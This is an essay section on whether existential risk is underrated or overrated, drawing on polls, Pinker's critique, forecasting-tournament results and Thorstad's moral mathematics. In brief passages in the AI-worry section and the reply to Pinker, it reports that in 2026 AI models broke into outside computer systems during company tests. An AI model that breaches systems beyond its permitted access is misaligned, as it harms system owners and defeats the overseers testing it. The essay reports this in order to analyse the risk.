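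A second wave came in the early 1980s. Parfit, the writer Jonathan Schell and the astronomer Carl Sagan each argued that the loss of all future generations would be worse than the immediate deaths. Research on nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that might follow a large nuclear war, influenced Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1982 a million people protested against nuclear weapons in New York's Central Park. Ord's parents took him on similar marches in Australia when he was a small child.

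Ord writes that all this happened "under the banner of nuclear war", so the concern did not extend to existential risk in general, and it faded after the Cold War. He is still hopeful, because environmentalism also became a major political cause only recently, in the two decades or so before he was born. Yet it was a large part of his moral education, and his generation finds it hard to believe that people ever ignored it. If existential risk follows the same path, this cause of neglect should weaken as people get used to the idea.

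The nuclear case suggests that familiarity may not last. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, he felt he had to remind readers that nuclear war was still possible. In his 2024 talk, he reported that the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had stopped funding the field, although he thought the risk had risen. Environmental campaigners also have an advantage that Ord's comparison leaves out. They can point to dirty rivers and smog that people see every day, while a world that avoids extinction looks the same as one that was never in danger.

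### Worry about AI in 2026

The risk from AI is now largely familiar, at least in the United States. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Bostrom's 2002 complaint that some of the gravest risks had gone almost unrecognised no longer applies to AI.

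The cause of the worry is less clear. In 2026 AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests, and some employees publicly resigned over safety. A single poll cannot show whether these events changed many people's views. Worry was already common in April 2023, when the polling company YouGov published results under the headline "AI doomsday worries many Americans".

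The poll also doesn't show how much priority voters give to AI, because people can be concerned about many things at once. The 2024 ranking by Coleman and colleagues is only a rough guide to this, because it covered extinction from any cause and opinion about AI may have changed since.

Worry and willingness to pay can differ for several reasons, some of them sensible. People can tell a pollster they are worried without giving anything up. Even when a survey asks for a sum of money, people who know they will not have to pay tend to exaggerate, by a factor of about three on average according to a review by List and Gallet (2001). Many people may also feel a stronger duty to help those who are suffering now. And, as Jones's formula implies, people who are very worried about AI but doubt that more spending would help can refuse to pay for it without contradicting themselves.

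When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans whether humanity could do anything to reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly, 92 percent said yes. But people in another sample thought governments could do far more than ordinary citizens, rating them 5.8 and 3.0 out of 7 on average. A worried person may therefore wait for the government to act, even without wanting to free ride.

Some people may also believe that governments are already acting. The median American in the 2022 survey thought that the world spends 2 percent of its income on reducing extinction risks and should spend 11 percent. Ord's ice cream comparison would put the true share below 0.1 percent. Participants may have had climate or defence budgets in mind, which would make their guess more reasonable. Otherwise they overestimated current spending more than twentyfold, a factual error that should be easier to correct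 than a bias.

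## Are the risks overrated instead?

Bostrom and Ord think that people who worry too little about the end of humanity often misjudge it, but people who worry a lot may misjudge it too. Critics also argue that the usual calculations exaggerate what is at stake, and that fear of extinction distracts from more pressing problems.

### Bias in the other direction

Bostrom himself described one such bias in 2002, which he called good-story bias. Much of what people see and read about the future is fiction, so scenarios that make good stories seem more realistic than they are. Films show heroes fighting off robot warriors, but hardly any show humanity suddenly dying out with nothing to replace it, because that would be dull to watch. Someone who corrects for the bias should consider dramatic scenarios less likely and undramatic ones more likely. Bostrom thought this correction might also raise the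 estimated probability of existential risks as a group.

Fiction has made robot uprisings familiar, which may lead some people to overrate the chance of one and others to dismiss any danger from AI as science fiction.

Bostrom thought the research on how people estimate risks was ambiguous. About three-quarters of motorists think they are safer than the typical driver, and most people think common misfortunes are more likely to happen to others. But one study found that people overestimated many everyday risks to their own health, and another found that the data were fairly consistent with people judging risks rationally. He added that even firm findings about personal risks might not apply to existential ones.

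The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and in a newspaper essay adapted from it, that people are biased towards alarm. They are bad at judging small probabilities, he says, so they imagine scenarios instead, and a science-fiction plot may worry them as much as a real hazard that is equally easy to picture. He adds that commentators have a motive to encourage alarm, because they seem serious when they predict disaster and complacent when they stay calm. Pinker's argument relies on the availability heuristic, which Ord uses to explain why people worry too little.

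A related mistake is the conjunction fallacy, which means judging a detailed story more likely than one of the claims in it. Yudkowsky, who is far more worried about AI than Pinker is, applied it to predictions about the future in *Burdensome Details*. Every added detail makes a prediction less likely, but it can also make the prediction sound more plausible. In one of his examples, it sounds more plausible that President Reagan will support unwed mothers if we add that he will also cut support to local governments.

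The fallacy is a good reason to distrust any particular story about how AI kills everyone. It is a weaker objection to the general claim that AI might do so, since that claim covers every possible route, including those nobody has thought of. Pinker observes that people's estimates of danger rise with the number of disasters they can imagine. Some of that rise may be justified, because disaster is more likely when there are more real ways it could happen.

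Pinker's better arguments are about the dangers themselves. He compares the fear of AI to the panic over the Y2K bug, a fault in how old software stored dates that many experts expected to cause chaos on 1 January 2000. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, but many countries and small businesses that made none had no problems either. In his view, an AI catastrophe would require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to hand it control without testing it. The machine would also have to be brilliant enough to take over the world yet misunderstand its instructions.

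Both parts of this argument look weaker now. Companies do test their models, but in 2026 some of those models broke into outside computer systems during the tests. And a machine could understand what people want and still pursue something else. Pinker still considers climate change and nuclear war real threats that are far from solved.

A belief can be true even if a bias produced it. Someone may fear AI because of films, or dismiss the danger because it has no precedent, and still be right. Psychologists can use statistics on causes of death to show that people overestimate the number of murders. They have no such statistics for extinction, so they cannot tell which group's estimates are too high or too low.

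Pinker similarly says that a stated probability for a very rare event is essentially a report of someone's confidence. But that applies to low numbers as well as high ones, and governments have to act on some estimate. Bostrom notes that before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but given what people knew at the time, it was still a risk.

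### A tournament between experts and forecasters

Many people who study existential risk chose the subject because they already found the arguments convincing. Most of those who found the arguments weak studied something else. When specialists give high estimates, it is therefore hard to tell how much is due to knowledge and how much to self-selection.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought believers and doubters together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mainly on short-range political and economic questions. They debated in teams for four months, with prizes for accuracy and for good arguments. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human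 extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Both estimates are well below Ord's 10 percent, though his figure covers a slightly longer period and includes catastrophes that leave survivors.

The experts were certainly self-selected to some extent. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which quotes the full report, about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Another commenter points out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual even among those who signed up. But the superforecasters were also a selected group, having earned their title on short-range questions, where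 predicting little change is often a good strategy.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that discussion did almost nothing to close the gap. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The format may also have contributed. One participant blamed the written comment threads and wanted calls in which people could examine each other's assumptions.

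By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the shorter-range questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of AI ability, the experts had given the results that occurred an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had thought 8.6 percent likely and the superforecasters 2.3 percent.

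The experts were more accurate on AI because they expected faster change than the superforecasters did. They also expected faster progress on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and this made them less accurate. They expected these machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no clear relation to what people believed about long-run risks.

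The AI scores weaken one reason for doubt, that powerful AI may be a long way off. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters were asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction by 2100 was then 1 percent, up from 0.225 percent for AI extinction among the same people. The experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent. By their own reasoning, superforecasters should worry more if AI progresses faster, but most of the disagreement would remain because it is about what such systems would do.

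All these percentages may be less reliable than they look. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, most of whom had more practice with probabilities or had already thought about the subject. But the effect casts serious doubt on the public's survey answers, such as the 5 percent median that Coleman and colleagues found.

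Even the superforecasters' low estimate does not imply that AI gets enough attention. With eight billion people alive, a 0.38 percent chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths. When participants divided an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. When they divided $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on such risks, the superforecasters put nuclear war first in their final answers. Hadshar suggests that they may think AI deserves less in total than nuclear war but is more underfunded at present. Participants were not asked whether the money should come from hospitals or schools, so their answers are little evidence of how much existential risk deserves overall.

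### How many future lives are at stake

Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives assumes that if humanity avoids extinction now, it will last for another billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that humanity would still face other dangers. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, it would need to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million every century.

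Suppose instead that the risk of extinction is r in every century, and that v people live in each century humanity survives. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up all the centuries gives:

expected future lives = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

Bostrom's scenario has a billion people per century. With a risk of 20 percent, close to Ord's one in six, the formula gives four billion future lives, less than a millionth of Bostrom's figure.

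The value of reducing the risk falls as well. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows that on these assumptions, removing this century's risk completely is worth one extra century of human life, whether the risk was 20 percent or 2 percent. A smaller cut is worth v ÷ r times the fall in probability, where v is the value of a century of human life and r is this century's risk. The cut of a millionth of one percentage point that Bostrom valued at 100 million lives would save 50 lives. If it cost $1 billion, that would be $20 million per life, compared with $10 per life on Bostrom's estimate.

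If the risk stays at 20 percent per century, a humanity that escapes today's danger can expect to last only about five centuries, counting this one. Pessimism about the future therefore makes preventing extinction now less valuable, which is the opposite of what most people on either side of the debate assume.

The best reply is that humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk falls to a very low level and stays there. Bostrom's 2013 paper compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which cannot stay where it is but could travel safely for a very long time if it reached space. The figures below come from applying Thorstad's model to the same tiny cut in this century's risk.

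| Risk of extinction | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 50 |
| 1% in every century | 1,000 |
| 20% this century, then one in a million per century | 10 million |
| None for a billion years after this century (Bostrom's assumption) | 100 million |

Thorstad considers the time of perils hypothesis poorly supported, since the risk would have to fall enormously and never rise again. But someone who gave the third row only a 1 percent chance would still value the cut at about 100,000 lives. The correction therefore settles the question only for people who are nearly certain that no safe period will come, or who refuse to act on small chances of enormous benefits.

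Thorstad also doubts that the population will be large in future centuries. He cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. In that case, less would be at stake in preventing extinction, even if humanity faced no other dangers. Nobody can forecast birth rates over thousands of years, but nobody can forecast that the population will stay constant for a billion years either.

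Thorstad's corrections don't affect Shulman and Thornley's case for American spending, which counts only living citizens and depends on the size of the risk and how much money can reduce it. A charitable donor who cares equally about everyone alive has a harder choice. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. Shulman and Thornley's package would save at least five million lives worldwide in expectation, at up to $80,000 each. Its AI portion, which costs at most $10 billion, would save lives as cheaply as bed nets if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 2,500. Although $400 billion could not all be spent on bed nets at $5,000 per life saved, giving little to existential risk may be a reasonable choice for donors who count only the living.

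### Whose values, and at whose expense

Other critics think the field pays attention to the wrong things. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked in the field, asked whose values define existential risk. They argued that the field relies heavily on a "techno-utopian approach". This combines the hope of using technology to transcend human limits, the view that more happy lives make a better world, and an overriding concern for the distant future. Few people hold all three views, yet these views influence which outcomes researchers count as catastrophes.

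Bostrom conceded part of Cremer and Kemp's objection in 2013, when he wrote that existential risk is partly an evaluative concept. Extinction is a matter of fact, but calling humanity's future hopelessly flawed requires a judgement about what is valuable. He argued that people who are unsure what is valuable should keep humanity's options open. That argument is persuasive for extinction, which very few people in surveys call good, but less persuasive for a peaceful civilisation that stops developing new technology, which many people would not see as a disaster. The objection therefore weakens the broad definition of existential risk more than it weakens the claim that humanity neglects extinction.

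Bostrom worried that new money would go to catastrophes that carry little or no existential risk. Thorstad cites work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden suggesting that preventing such catastrophes could be the better investment, even for someone who cares about future generations. If the population is going to shrink anyway, a war or famine in the coming decades could reduce the number of future people by a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would, and such disasters are probably much more likely than extinction.

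The most common complaint about warnings of extinction from AI is that they distract people from the harm it already does, such as discrimination by automated systems. Pinker makes a general version of this argument when he says humanity has a "finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety". Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

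At least in the short run, then, worry about one danger does not seem to reduce worry about another. But the experiments measured people's opinions after they had read a few headlines. The complaint could still be true of parliaments, which have limited time, and research funders, which have limited budgets.

Pinker also fears that talk of doom makes people give up. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of those who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey does not show that this expectation caused them to agree. Coleman and colleagues found that nearly all the Americans they asked thought humanity could do something about the risk.

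### Alarm as a pretext

Pinker's most serious warning is that false alarms can cause catastrophes. He blames the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on fear of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles. In 2003 the United States justified invading Iraq by citing the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons.

The year before that invasion, Bostrom had defended pre-emptive force in extreme cases. He imagined a country refusing controls on a form of nanotechnology that could destroy all life on Earth. If persuasion failed, he argued, other states should be ready to attack, even if that country had not yet used violence. By 2013 he was putting more weight on the danger that "speculative risk-mongering" could become an excuse for aggression or for restricting civil liberties.

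The two positions are compatible but hard to combine in practice. A government that attacks to prevent an existential catastrophe must act before anyone can know whether the danger is real. In 2002 Bostrom proposed that the attackers use no more force than necessary and perhaps compensate the people of the country they attack. Neither safeguard would stop a government that had misjudged the threat, as the American government did in Iraq.
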